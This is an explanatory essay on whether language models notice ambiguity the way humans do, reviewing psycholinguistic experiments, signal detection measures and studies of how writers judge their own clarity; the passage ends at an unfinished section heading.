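# Do Language Models Notice Ambiguity Where Humans Do?

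## What ambiguity is and three ways of noticing it

An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings in its context. Ambiguity is normal in human language. As the linguist Thomas Wasow observes in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, most words have several dictionary senses, the most common words tend to have the most senses, and most well-formed sentences allow more than one grammatical analysis. People usually talk and write without remarking on it. But when a second meaning matters and nobody notices it, a contract can end up in court, or a programmer can build the wrong thing.

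The same risk now applies to language models, computer systems that assign probabilities to sequences of words and that many people use to answer questions and carry out written instructions. A model that receives an ambiguous instruction may choose one meaning and act on it, as a human assistant may. Experiments can test whether people and models overlook the same ambiguities, but experimenters have used "ambiguity" and "noticing" to mean several different things, and their results are hard to compare without first distinguishing those meanings.

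### Kinds of ambiguity

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a single word has more than one meaning. In "I went to the bank", the bank could be a financial institution or a riverside. Attachment ambiguity occurs when a phrase can modify more than one part of a sentence. In "We saw a man with a telescope", either the man has the telescope or we looked through it. Scope ambiguity concerns how much of a sentence a word like "every", "two" or "not" applies to. "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" can mean that everyone speaks the same two languages, or only that each person speaks two, which may differ from person to person. Pronoun ambiguity concerns coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing. *Ambiguity* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "everyone loves his mother", which can mean that each person loves their own mother or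 that everyone loves one particular man's mother.

Some cases don't fit the scheme. "The chicken is ready to eat" may describe a hungry chicken or a cooked one, and Wasow, whose example uses a lamb, finds no compelling reason to attribute the difference to a word, a structure or a scope. In *Dimensions of Ambiguity*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig (1987) shows that the preferred reading changes with the animal. People in our culture don't eat dogs, so "The dog is ready to eat" suggests a hungry dog. With clams, the preferred reading is that they are ready to be eaten. The grammar is the same each time, so readers choose between the meanings using their knowledge of the world.

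Context usually settles what a sentence means, but only for a reader who can use it. In *Sources of disambiguating information*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott cautions against concluding that sentences in context are hardly ever ambiguous. "I went to town to deposit my check at the bank" seems clear, but only to someone who knows that nobody deposits checks in the side of a river. Two people with different knowledge, or a person and a machine, can therefore read the same words in the same setting and differ on whether a second meaning is still possible.

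In everyday speech, people lump underspecification and vagueness together with ambiguity. A sentence is underspecified when it omits a detail that someone needs to act or answer, such as the year in "Who was the president?" Wildenburg (2023), in *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models*, gives the example "We will meet there". A reader has to find out who "we" are and where "there" is, but once they know, the sentence has only one reading. A vague word has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. For example, no exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't. Wasow's example "trillion" is both ambiguous and vague. It can denote either 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>18</sup>, and people also use it vaguely to mean an awful lot.

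Norvig illustrates the difference between ambiguity and lack of detail with two promises. "I'll do it tomorrow" merely lacks detail, since it leaves open whether that means morning or afternoon. "I'll do it next Friday", said on a Sunday, is ambiguous, at least in some dialects, because it could mean five days away or twelve.

The border between ambiguity and underspecification is not always easy to find. A diner who orders filet mignon and gets it raw will protest that this was not what they meant, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order had one meaning and left the cooking unspecified. Wildenburg suggests seeing underspecification as a generalisation of ambiguity, and built a test set that covers both. The distinction matters for detection, even though either fault can lead someone following instructions to the wrong result. A careful checker can often find an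 omission by listing what the task requires and looking for what is missing, but an ambiguous sentence usually looks complete once the checker has read it one way.

### Processing, judgement and action

Researchers use "sensitivity to ambiguity" to describe any of three things they measure. The first is a change in processing, where a reader slows down or looks back, or a model's probabilities shift. The second is an explicit judgement that the text is ambiguous. The third is an action, typically a clarifying question, which asks the user or writer which reading they meant.

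Suppose a woman reads the telescope sentence halfway through a story. An eye-tracker records a slight pause at "telescope" while she works out where the phrase belongs. She pictures a man carrying a telescope and reads on, unaware that she chose between readings. She would not describe the sentence as ambiguous if she retold the story, and she sees nothing to ask the author about. Her processing changed at the point of choice, but she did not notice the ambiguity in the strict sense, which means becoming aware that a second reading exists.

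If somebody now asks her whether the sentence is ambiguous, she will probably look again and find the other reading. This is prompted recognition, and the question helps her by alerting her that there may be something to find. A test made up entirely of such questions can show what she is able to recognise when asked, but not whether she would have noticed it on her own.

Norvig also points out that people sometimes notice an ambiguity but still clearly prefer one interpretation. They then have little reason to interrupt, so their not asking does not prove that they missed the ambiguity. In other cases, he says, people are confused, and very often they choose one interpretation without being conscious of the alternatives. He explains this by comparing comprehension to a best-first search, in which the listener tries the most promising reading first and never considers some valid readings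 because they come later in the search. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity in written documents, calls the result "unconscious disambiguation", in which the reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only meaning of the text.

The sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" suggests that readers may reanalyze a sentence without being strongly aware of it. They take "raced" as the main verb, reach "fell", and have to start again (the horse that someone raced past the barn is the one that fell). Most people notice the disruption. According to Norvig, most find it much milder when the sentence continues "down and broke its leg", perhaps because the extra words give them time to repair the analysis before the end. If that is right, readers make the same repair in both sentences but are strongly aware of it only in the shorter one. The evidence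 is informants' impressions rather than measurements, and the ambiguity is temporary, since only one meaning remains by the last word. Still, the example shows why researchers cannot infer awareness directly from reading times.

The same distinction applies to models. After the telescope sentence, a language model's probabilities might be split between continuations in which the man puts his telescope away and continuations in which we put away ours, while its written answer assumes one reading without mentioning the other. Wildenburg tested models in three ways. Prompts asked the model directly about a sentence. Perplexity measured how improbable a text was by the model's own probabilities. Diagnostic classifiers, which are small programs trained on a model's internal states, tried to predict whether a sentence was underspecified. The prompts elicit a judgement, while perplexity and the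 classifiers measure processing. A classifier may succeed because the information is present in the model, even if the model doesn't use it in its replies. None of these methods tests whether a model asks for clarification while working on a user's task.

### One doubtful reader or several certain ones

Calling a text ambiguous can mean that one reader is uncertain what it means, or that readers as a group would disagree about it, however certain each of them is. The legal scholars Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani draw this distinction in an abstract that appears in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). In a survey, nearly 1,000 law students gave very different answers depending on which way the question was put.

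Suppose that on a Sunday a manager tells ten colleagues to send in a report "next Friday". Six think the report is due in five days, four think it is due in twelve, and none of them feels unsure. The instruction is unambiguous if we measure ambiguity by individual uncertainty, but highly ambiguous if we measure it by disagreement, and four or six reports will arrive on the wrong day. Conversely, ten people can each feel unsure about a tangled sentence and still all choose the same interpretation.

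Chantree (2007), in *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements*, built a method for software documents around the difference between unacknowledged and acknowledged ambiguity. Ambiguity is unacknowledged when readers interpret a phrase differently and each is unaware that the others do. It is acknowledged when they recognise that the phrase has more than one reading, although new readers may still miss it. The thesis takes human perception as the only valid criterion for judging ambiguity, so the method starts from a survey of how people read each phrase. Phrases on which readers diverge beyond an adjustable threshold are "nocuous" and need rewriting. An engineer might set the threshold strictly for a safety-critical system and more loosely elsewhere.

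Textualists, who hold that courts should follow the wording of a law, often object that disagreement among lawyers or judges does not by itself make a text ambiguous, as Bryan Garner reports in the *ABA Journal*. They have a point, because people can also disagree when they read in a hurry or want a particular result. The legal alternative is to call a text ambiguous if it admits more than one reasonable interpretation. But "reasonable" is vague, and Garner complains that the doctrine almost never specifies how much support a competing reading needs to qualify. Chantree's threshold, by contrast, is an explicit number that people can dispute.

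Disagreement seems the more useful standard for people who write instructions for others, because the harm comes when a reader takes a different meaning from the one the writer intended, whether or not either of them felt any doubt. It is also the hardest standard for a lone reader to apply, since people can check their own uncertainty at once but can only guess how ten others would read the sentence. A model answering on its own has the same problem, and its high confidence in a reading is no evidence that others share it.

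### What expert labels record

To test people or models, a researcher needs sentences with known answers. Linguists or trained annotators often supply these answers, and they find many readings because they search for them. A sentence like "We saw a man with a telescope" has two grammatical analyses. With a second phrase ("in a strange hat with a telescope"), it has five, and with a third it has 14. These counts are Catalan numbers, which grow faster than any polynomial. Wasow mentions a computer system that found 455 analyses of the request "List sales of the products produced in 1973 with the products produced in 1972". Wasow also remarks that structural ambiguities are extremely common and that people rarely notice them in ordinary use.

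Some readings are nearly impossible to hear, even for a native speaker with time to think. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could grammatically mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody is tempted to hear it that way, so the best theory of a language may imply ambiguities that no speaker ever intends.

The label "ambiguous" on a test item is good evidence that a person who looked for a second reading found one. It is much weaker evidence that an unprompted reader would notice that reading, or that two readers would disagree. A model fails the linguist's test if it overlooks the reading with the unlucky driver, even though people overlook it too. If the model stops to ask about the driver, it passes the test but would exasperate its user. Experts also miss ambiguities. An annotator in whose dialect "next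 Friday" has only one meaning may well mark the sentence as clear, which makes the answer key wrong for people who understand the phrase differently.

Surveys such as Chantree's get closer to ordinary reading because they collect many people's judgements instead of one specialist's. But people answering a questionnaire about ambiguity know to look for it. To measure unprompted noticing, an experimenter has to observe how readers respond to a sentence when nobody has mentioned ambiguity.

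### Hits, false alarms and d′

Measuring how well a person or model detects ambiguity takes two numbers, whatever the source of the labels. The hit rate is the share of ambiguous items they call ambiguous, and the false alarm rate is the share of unambiguous items they call ambiguous. The hit rate alone is not enough, because anyone can reach 100% by calling every item ambiguous.

The two rates mix up an ability and a habit, and signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, is a way of separating them. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the theory supposes that each item produces some inner amount of evidence, and that the person answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. In the present case the evidence would be how strongly a sentence strikes the reader as having a second meaning. Ambiguous sentences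 produce more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap. Lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together. Only a detector whose distributions overlap less can gain hits while cutting false alarms. The distance between the means of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation, is the measure of that ability:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. Proportions above one half give positive values, and those below give negative ones. A d′ of 0 means the detector cannot tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones at all.

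Suppose detector A catches 70% of ambiguous sentences and wrongly flags 50% of clear ones. Its d′ is 0.52 − 0, or about 0.52. If detector B catches 20% of ambiguous sentences and wrongly flags 5% of clear ones, its d′ is −0.84 − (−1.64), or about 0.80.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 5% |
| Correct answers, if half the items are ambiguous | 60% | 57.5% |
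| d′ | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Detector B flags far fewer sentences than Detector A and is better at telling ambiguous sentences from clear ones, although its plain accuracy is lower. If B's criterion were lowered until it also caught 70% of the ambiguous sentences, the theory implies that it would wrongly flag about 39% of the clear ones, compared with 50% for A.

Separating sensitivity from bias matters because they need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still tell good items from bad but have become more reluctant to call one faulty, so trying to restore their sensitivity would not help. Similarly, a model that rarely calls a sentence ambiguous may only need a lower threshold for doing so. But if its d′ is near zero, lowering the threshold will just produce more false alarms.

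d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. Researchers cannot check these assumptions with yes-or-no answers, but they can check for equal width by asking for graded confidence ratings instead. The concern is greatest when two detectors have very different criteria, as A and B do. A′, an alternative measure that does not assume bell curves, gives 0.67 for A and 0.73 for B, the same order with a smaller gap. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem, because z is then infinite. When a detector never flags anything, both rates are zero, and most researchers set d′ to 0.

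Which detector is better depends on its use as well as its d′. Out of 1,000 instructions, 100 of them ambiguous, A would flag 520, 70 of them correctly. B would flag 65, 20 of them correctly, and miss 80 ambiguous instructions. Someone drafting a shopping list would prefer B, but someone drafting the controls of a nuclear plant might accept A's 450 false alarms because it misses fewer ambiguous instructions.

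Who bears those consequences depends on how the work is divided. The principal is the person or organisation a model acts for. The working model carries out the task, and a supervising model checks, scores or approves its work. If the principal asks for a report "next Friday", the working model has to choose a date or ask, and the supervising model has to decide whether the date is right. Both models have only the principal's words and any context that came with them. The principal knows which Friday they meant and may never realise that the phrase could mean another.

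## When readers notice a second meaning and when they miss it

A reader who takes "next Friday" to mean a date five days away has usually not considered any other date. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how readers end up with only one meaning, mostly by timing people while they read or answer questions. Far fewer experiments have asked people directly whether they noticed a second meaning.

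### From several senses to one reading

According to *Recovery from Misinterpretations* (2020), some estimates suggest that up to 80% of frequently used English words are ambiguous. Reading would be very slow if readers stopped to consider every such word.

Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, studied what happens to a word's unneeded senses. People listened to sentences containing an ambiguous word such as "scale", in a context that fitted only one of its senses. A string of letters then appeared on a screen, and the listener decided as quickly as possible whether it was a real word. People make this decision faster when a related idea is already active in their minds. Immediately after the ambiguous word, listeners were faster on words related to either sense, even if one sense was rare and didn't fit the sentence. A second and a half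 later, they were faster only on words related to the sense that fitted.

When a listener hears an ambiguous word, several senses become active, and all but one fade almost at once. This doesn't show that the listener notices more than one sense. After hearing a sentence about weighing a parcel on scales, a listener may recognise a word about fish slightly faster without ever having thought that the sentence might be about fish.

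Something similar seems to happen with whole sentences. Foss, Bever and Silver (1968), in *The comprehension and verification of ambiguous sentences*, gave 40 undergraduates sentences, each followed by a picture, and timed how long they took to say whether the picture showed what the sentence meant. A pre-test had established which meaning of each ambiguous sentence people expected. When the picture showed the expected meaning, the students were no slower than with unambiguous sentences. When it showed the unexpected meaning, they took longer than with matching control sentences. Foss and colleagues concluded that people tend to interpret an ambiguous sentence in only one way, and that they can recover the other meaning later if they need it, but doing so takes time.

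The students recovered the other meaning because they were looking at a picture that didn't match the meaning they had in mind. People following written instructions often get no such signal. If the expected reading leads to a sensible action, as both readings of "next Friday" do, the reader has no reason to reread the sentence.

### Readers who leave the choice open

People can also miss an ambiguity without settling on either meaning. According to the theory of good-enough processing, readers interpret a sentence only as fully as their task requires. If the task doesn't depend on who did what, they may never work that out.

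Some of the evidence for the theory comes from sentences that have only one meaning. Christianson and colleagues (2001) had people read "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". The readers correctly answered that the baby played in the crib, but surprisingly often they also said that Anna had dressed the baby, which the grammar rules out because Anna was dressing herself. They had corrected their first reading of the sentence's structure but kept part of the meaning that came with it. Experimenters have since tested language models on sentences of this kind.

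Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, applied the idea to sentences that remain ambiguous to the end. They wanted to explain a puzzling result from earlier studies, the ambiguity advantage: people sometimes read ambiguous sentences faster than clear ones. One might expect two competing meanings to slow a reader down. The researchers wrote 36 sets of three sentences, like these:

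- "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated." Either woman may have done the scratching.
- "The son of the princess who scratched himself in public was terribly humiliated." Only the son can have done it.
- "The son of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated." Only the princess can have done it.

The participants, 144 students at Michigan State University, read each sentence one word at a time, pressing a button to replace each word with the next. They saw only one version from each set. Three groups of 48 differed only in the questions that followed the sentences. One group answered a question about the scratching after every such sentence ("Did the maid scratch in public?"). Another answered a superficial question every time ("Was anyone humiliated?"). The third answered a superficial question after about one sentence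 in twelve.

Students who expected questions about the scratching read more carefully. They spent an average of 586 milliseconds on "herself" or "himself", compared with 449 and 472 in the groups with superficial questions. Only the students with superficial questions, which didn't depend on the ambiguity, showed the full ambiguity advantage. They read the next few words, "in public", faster in the ambiguous sentences than in either clear version. The students with questions about the scratching read these words faster in the ambiguous sentences than in the version where the son did the scratching, but no faster than in the version where the princess did.

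The result is less solid than that summary suggests. In the superficial groups, the advantage over the version about the son was clear, but the advantage over the version about the princess was only just statistically significant when Swets and colleagues averaged over students, and not significant when they averaged over sentences.

Students took longer to answer questions about the scratching when the sentence was ambiguous than when it was clear. If they had already decided who scratched, they should have answered just as quickly. Swets and colleagues inferred that the students had often left the matter open while reading and decided only when asked. About 58% of the students' answers about the ambiguous sentences favoured the princess. By contrast, students got between 92% and 95% of the superficial questions right, whichever version they had read.

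### Did the readers choose after all?

The main rival explanation is the race model, in which a reader works on two analyses of a sentence at once and always adopts whichever is finished first. Which one finishes first varies from reader to reader and from sentence to sentence. Nobody has to go back in an ambiguous sentence, because either analysis is acceptable. In a clear sentence, the next word rules out one of the analyses, and readers who adopted that one lose time repairing it.

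Suppose 58% of readers initially choose the princess and a repair takes 100 milliseconds. Repairs then add an average of 58 milliseconds to the version about the son, 42 to the version about the princess, and none to the ambiguous version. Readers therefore finish the ambiguous sentence fastest, even though every reader has chosen a meaning.

The race model has trouble explaining the effect of the questions. Expecting harder questions might slow everyone down, but it should not change which version is fastest. Yet the ambiguous sentences lost their advantage over the version about the princess when students expected questions about the scratching. To explain this, a defender of the model would have to suppose that the princess analysis always wins the race in that group, while still supposing that both analyses sometimes win in order to explain the other groups' results.

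A defender of the race model can better explain the slow answers as a sign that readers noticed the second meaning late. Swets and colleagues grant that people who settled on one interpretation while reading might start looking for others when they face a long series of questions about the same ambiguity. They call this a reasonable extension of the race model, but say that nothing else supports it. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the students could only answer yes or no, and nobody asked whether they had seen two meanings.

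Logačev and Vasishth (2016), in *Understanding underspecification*, reanalysed the raw data. They argued that a student who leaves the choice open should read faster but take longer to answer on that same occasion. Averages over all occasions can hide this pattern or falsely suggest it. They therefore built several computational models of how people might read and compared how well each fitted the reading times, answering times and answers of the group that had questions about the scratching. They left out 11 of the 48 students because they had got at least half the questions wrong for one of the clear versions.

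Among the remaining students, answers took about 3.0 seconds for ambiguous sentences, 2.8 seconds for the version about the son and 2.5 seconds for the version about the princess. But a model in which readers always chose one meaning fitted the data somewhat better than either of two models in which they sometimes didn't. Logačev and Vasishth concluded that the data did not clearly show that readers leave the choice open, but still thought it reasonable to assume that they sometimes do, given other evidence for good-enough processing.

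They also describe an explanation by Roger Levy that doesn't depend on readers being lazy or repairing a misreading. People read predictable words faster. Both attachments lead to "himself" after "the son of the colonel who shot", but only one does after "the daughter of the colonel who shot". If a reader thinks the two attachments equally likely and expects "himself" or "herself" next, "himself" is certain in the first case and has a 50% chance in the second. Readers then get through the ambiguous sentence faster because its wording is more predictable.

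In *The processing of ambiguous pronominal reference is sensitive to depth of processing*, Creemers and Meyer (2022) used pronouns as another test of whether the task matters. In their study, 156 Dutch speakers read sentences such as "Abel lent Gijs the book before he went on holiday", where "he" could be either man. In the clear versions, one of the two people was a woman. Half the participants answered questions about the lending, which they could do without working out who "he" was. The other half had to work it out to answer questions such as "Who went on holiday?"

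Readers who needed the pronoun slowed down when it was ambiguous. Two words after it, they took an average of 355 milliseconds, compared with 338 and 345 in the two clear versions. Readers who didn't need it took 285 milliseconds, compared with 288 and 285, and the differences were not significant. Creemers and Meyer set out to replicate an earlier English study by Stewart and colleagues, and their finding matches it. The finding conflicts with an eye-tracking study by Grant and colleagues, in which people read sentences with ambiguous pronouns faster than sentences with clear ones.

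The Dutch results support the claim that readers adjust their effort to the questions they expect, but not the claim that leaving an ambiguity alone saves time, because they showed no significant saving. It seems fairly safe to conclude that an ambiguity people don't need to resolve takes little or no extra effort to read, though the reason is less certain.

The dispute matters because it affects whether readers would notice the ambiguity if someone checked their understanding. Readers who have already chosen a meaning will name the princess or the maid without realizing that the sentence allows either. Those who haven't must go back and work it out, which gives them a chance to notice the ambiguity. Neither kind of reader is likely to mention it unprompted.

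### How many trees did the children climb?

Readers seem to miss scope ambiguity in much the same way. "Every kid climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed some tree or that they all climbed the same one. In *Semantic Underspecification and Anaphora*, Dwivedi and Goldhawk (2009) report that when 32 people chose between a continuation about "the trees" and one about "the tree", they chose the plural 73% of the time. The rate ranged from 20% to 100% across sentences.

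Dwivedi and Goldhawk picked 24 sentences for which at least 93% of the choices had been plural and had 80 other people read them word by word. Each was followed by a sentence beginning "The trees were" or "The tree was". The researchers found no reliable difference in reading time for either continuation, compared with controls in which the first sentence was clear. If readers had already pictured several trees, the singular should have slowed them down. The ambiguous first sentences were, if anything, easy to read, with people spending an average of 484 milliseconds on the last word, compared with 536 on the last word of a control.

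This looks like good-enough processing, because people have a strong preference when they must choose but don't seem to have acted on it while reading. The control sentences weaken the case because they used "that tree" or "those trees", as in "Every kid climbed that tree", although no tree had been mentioned before. Wondering which tree was meant could itself slow a reader. The finding that neither continuation caused trouble depends less on the controls, but it is a null result, and Kurtzman and MacDonald had earlier found that readers did prefer the plural. The comprehension questions concerned other sentences and were deliberately superficial, so participants had no reason to work out how many trees there were.

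### What people find when they search

For *In search of ambiguity* (1967), MacKay and Bever asked people to look for the ambiguity in sentences and timed how long they took to say they had found it. People were fastest when a single word was ambiguous. They were slower when the words could be grouped in two ways, as in "The stout doctor's wife stayed at home", where either the doctor or the wife is stout. They were slowest when the two meanings gave the same words different grammatical roles, as in "The mayor ordered the police to stop drinking", where either the police or the public may be drinking.

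Linguists of the time called the stout-doctor kind "surface" ambiguity and the mayor kind "deep" ambiguity, because the dominant grammatical theory could represent the difference between the mayor's two orders only at an underlying level of structure. The ranking of the response times seemed to show that this underlying level was psychologically real.

In *The Recognition of Ambiguity*, Prideaux and Baker doubted that deep ambiguity itself had slowed MacKay and Bever's participants. Most of the deep sentences had two clauses, while nearly all the others had one, so people may have been slow because the sentences were more complex. The participants had also known that every sentence was ambiguous. Prideaux and Baker wrote 32 sentences, each with 12 words and two clauses. Eight contained an ambiguous word, eight a surface ambiguity and eight a deep one; the other eight were unambiguous. Thirty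 students with no training in linguistics saw each sentence for seven seconds and marked whether it was ambiguous.

The students missed 35% of the ambiguous words, 45% of the surface ambiguities and 49% of the deep ones. They missed statistically significantly fewer words than either kind of structure, but the difference between surface and deep ambiguities was not significant. Ambiguity therefore seems easier to notice in words than in structures, and the distinction between surface and deep ambiguities probably reflected the number of clauses.

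These error rates matter more here than the dispute about grammar. The students missed about two in five ambiguous sentences, even though they had just seen examples of every type and their only task was to look for ambiguity in one short sentence at a time. Afterwards they had great difficulty writing down the two meanings of the sentences they had marked. Prideaux and Baker scored errors only on the ambiguous sentences, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with these figures.

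All of this describes what people recognize when asked to look for ambiguity, and they may still miss the same types of ambiguity in ordinary reading. Ambiguous words, for example, are the type people detect best when asked, but people routinely read them without noticing a second meaning.

### Does an even balance help?

We might expect people to notice an ambiguity when its two readings are about equally likely, and to miss it when one is much more likely. The picture study by Foss and colleagues fits the second half of this, since the unexpected meaning was not immediately available. But as Norvig remarked, people may notice a second reading and not mention it because they clearly prefer the first.

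There is only poor evidence that readers are more likely to notice a second meaning when the two meanings are evenly balanced. The sentences about the maid and the princess split readers 58 to 42, yet students who expected superficial questions read them faster than clear sentences. The students were not asked what they noticed, but they showed no sign of hesitating between two likely meanings. An even balance makes two people more likely to disagree, but these experiments largely do not test whether it also makes one person more likely to notice both meanings.

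### When both meanings fit the scene

*Judging the veracity of ambiguous sentences* (1970) comes closest to measuring whether people notice ambiguity unprompted. Eighty people each saw a picture, heard a sentence, and judged whether the sentence was true of the picture. The first five sentences were unambiguous and had the same structure, and the sixth was ambiguous. The researchers recorded how long people took to respond and whether they said they had seen the ambiguity before responding.

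People noticed the ambiguity most often when both meanings were true of the picture. They responded fastest when both meanings were false. Those who said they had noticed the ambiguity before answering took longer than those who said they hadn't. These differences were clear only for the first ambiguous sentence each person heard.

That last detail suggests a problem with most other experiments in this area. Hearing one ambiguous sentence may be enough to make people listen differently to the next, so a test with dozens of them, like Prideaux and Baker's, measures people who are already alert to ambiguity. An experimenter who wants to know what people notice in ordinary life may get only one good trial per person.

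People noticed the ambiguity less often when one meaning was true of the picture and the other false. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on readers to catch ambiguities, because in these cases the answer depends on which meaning the listener chooses. When both meanings are true, the listener will answer "true" either way, so missing the ambiguity does no harm. A possible reason is that a picture showing both situations keeps both meanings in view, while a picture showing only one makes people more likely to settle on that meaning. A programmer who sees only one sensible way to fit a requirement into the existing software may be in the same position. The person who wrote the requirement had one meaning in mind from the start and is often no better placed to foresee the misunderstanding.

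The slower responses are harder to interpret, because noticing an ambiguity may take time, or people who respond slowly may have more time to notice. People also reported for themselves whether they had noticed, and some may have claimed to have seen an ambiguity that they worked out only when the researcher mentioned it.

### Descriptions that fit two arrangements

Most of these experiments used isolated sentences. Laursen (2024), in *Situational Ambiguity and Ageing*, hid the ambiguity in ordinary-looking paragraphs. In one, about a seaside town with three annual events, readers learn that the folk festival is more popular than the Grand Prix and, a little later, that the sailing festival is too. Remarks about the town's income and growing crowds appear between and after these two statements. Readers then have to rank the events by popularity, but the paragraph doesn't establish which of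 the two festivals is more popular. Other paragraphs describe spatial positions, such as those of two buildings that both stand to the left of a dock.

Each sentence in these paragraphs has only one meaning, so the paragraphs are underspecified rather than strictly ambiguous. A reader can still make a similar mistake, by building one arrangement that fits the whole text and never realising that another fits equally well.

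In the earliest version of Laursen's test, 145 people whose data passed the quality checks read two paragraphs at a time, then chose among three answers, including "there is not enough information". Later experiments used one paragraph at a time and four answers, and compared people who were on average in their twenties and thirties with people in their sixties. The text always disappeared before the questions appeared. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For an ambiguous paragraph, the correct answer was "there is not enough information".

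| Question and readers | Ambiguous, non-spatial | Ambiguous, spatial | Clear, non-spatial | Clear, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs at a time | 54% | 33% | 79% | 67% |
| How one item stands to another, younger | 39% | 24% | 71% | 60% |
| How one item stands to another, older | 44% | 25% | 72% | 66% |
| Which item is in the middle, younger | 58% | 42% | 74% | 64% |
| Which item is in the middle, older | 62% | 50% | 70% | 69% |

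People missed the problem in about half the non-spatial paragraphs and well over half the spatial ones. The three lowest figures for the spatial paragraphs are about what random guessing would produce. Readers still had some ability to detect the problem, since in the two-paragraph experiment they chose "there is not enough information" more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In that experiment, 21% of answers to clear non-spatial paragraphs were wrong, so the false alarm rate for non-spatial paragraphs was at most 21%. With a hit rate of 54%, this gives a d′ of at least about 0.9.

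Some of the misses are failures of memory. Readers also got between a fifth and two fifths of the clear paragraphs wrong, presumably because they had forgotten who was richer than whom or what stood to the left of what. The extra errors they made on ambiguous paragraphs are better evidence that they fail to notice second meanings.

Changing the question had a large effect. Among younger readers, detection rose from 39% to 58% on non-spatial paragraphs and from 24% to 42% on spatial ones. Suppose a text puts both an apple and a pear to the right of an orange. A reader asked whether a hand on the apple must move left or right to reach the pear can answer immediately from the one arrangement they have in mind. Laursen suggests that some readers don't even build a full arrangement, but remember a single sentence and guess the rest. Asking which fruit is in the middle makes this harder, because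 the reader has to fit the two sentences together.

The two experiments had different participants, and the questions about the middle were also much shorter, so the comparison is imperfect. But accuracy on the clear paragraphs hardly changed. Readers should have made more mistakes on those paragraphs if they had merely become more willing to answer "there is not enough information", and fewer if the shorter questions had made everything easier. The new question most likely helped them see the second arrangement. Age made little difference overall, although older readers detected ambiguity somewhat better than younger ones when the question was about the middle.

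*Ambiguity detection and mental models of discourse* (Khemlani, 2024) reproduces the abstract of a paper from the same project, which describes the research as a study of whether people notice more than one interpretation "without being prompted". But the participants knew from the start that they should answer "there is not enough information" if more than one arrangement was possible, and this option was on the screen every time. They were less alert to ambiguity than people searching single sentences for it, but more alert than someone reading a colleague's message. However, a colleague's message stays on the screen, so a reader who has doubts can look again.

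### Conditions that help or hinder noticing

The table summarizes these conditions. There is little direct evidence on whether readers notice ambiguity unprompted, and several rows rely on reading times or on people who knew that ambiguity might occur.

| Condition | What readers tend to do | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning is expected and nothing contradicts it | Miss the other meaning | Foss and colleagues | Fair. Response times from 40 students, with no measure of awareness |
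| The task doesn't depend on the ambiguity | Read on without slowing down | Swets and colleagues; Creemers and Meyer | Good for reading times, thin for noticing. The cause is in dispute |
| The task depends on the ambiguity | Take more time and choose a meaning | Swets and colleagues; Creemers and Meyer | Good for extra effort, thin for noticing |
| The readings are evenly balanced | Disagree with one another, perhaps without noticing | Swets and colleagues | Thin. The experiment did not measure noticing |
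| The ambiguity is in a word rather than the structure | Find it more often when they search | Prideaux and Baker | Fair for prompted readers, thin for unprompted ones |
| The ambiguity is one of scope | Read on, possibly without choosing | Dwivedi and Goldhawk | Thin. The controls may have been hard to read |
| Both meanings are true of the scene | Notice more often | *Judging the veracity of ambiguous sentences* | Thin. One experiment, relying on people's own reports |
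| A paragraph fits two arrangements | Miss the second in about half of cases or more | Laursen | Fair. Several experiments, but readers knew that "not enough information" could be right |
| A question makes the reader fit all the details together | Notice more often | Laursen | Fair. The comparison is between different groups of people |

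## How well speakers judge the clarity of their own words

Readers who miss a second meaning rely on the writer to have removed it. The writer knows best what the words are supposed to mean, but that knowledge makes the other meaning harder to notice. A manager who writes "next Friday" on a Sunday has a date in mind, and she thinks of that date every time she rereads the phrase.

Most research on this is about speech rather than writing. Some experimenters asked speakers to predict whether a listener would understand them. Others instead counted how often speakers chose clearer words.

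### What a speaker would have to work out

To catch the ambiguity, the manager has to set her own meaning aside and ask what else the words could mean. She then has to estimate how likely this particular reader is to choose the wrong meaning, given what the reader knows. If that probability is *p*, a mistake costs *L* and rewording costs *c*, she should reword when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Writing out the date takes a few seconds, and a late report might waste an afternoon, so she should add the date even if only one reader in a hundred would otherwise get it wrong. But if she doesn't realize that a reader could think she meant a different date, she treats *p*, the chance of a misreading, as zero and sees no reason to write the date out.

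The hardest part of spotting ambiguity in one's own words is probably thinking of the second meaning at all. In Onifer and Swinney's experiment, when a word had two meanings, the one that didn't fit the sentence soon faded. A speaker's intention presumably favors one meaning at least as strongly as the rest of a sentence does, so the other meaning should fade at least as fast.

### Predicting what the listener understood

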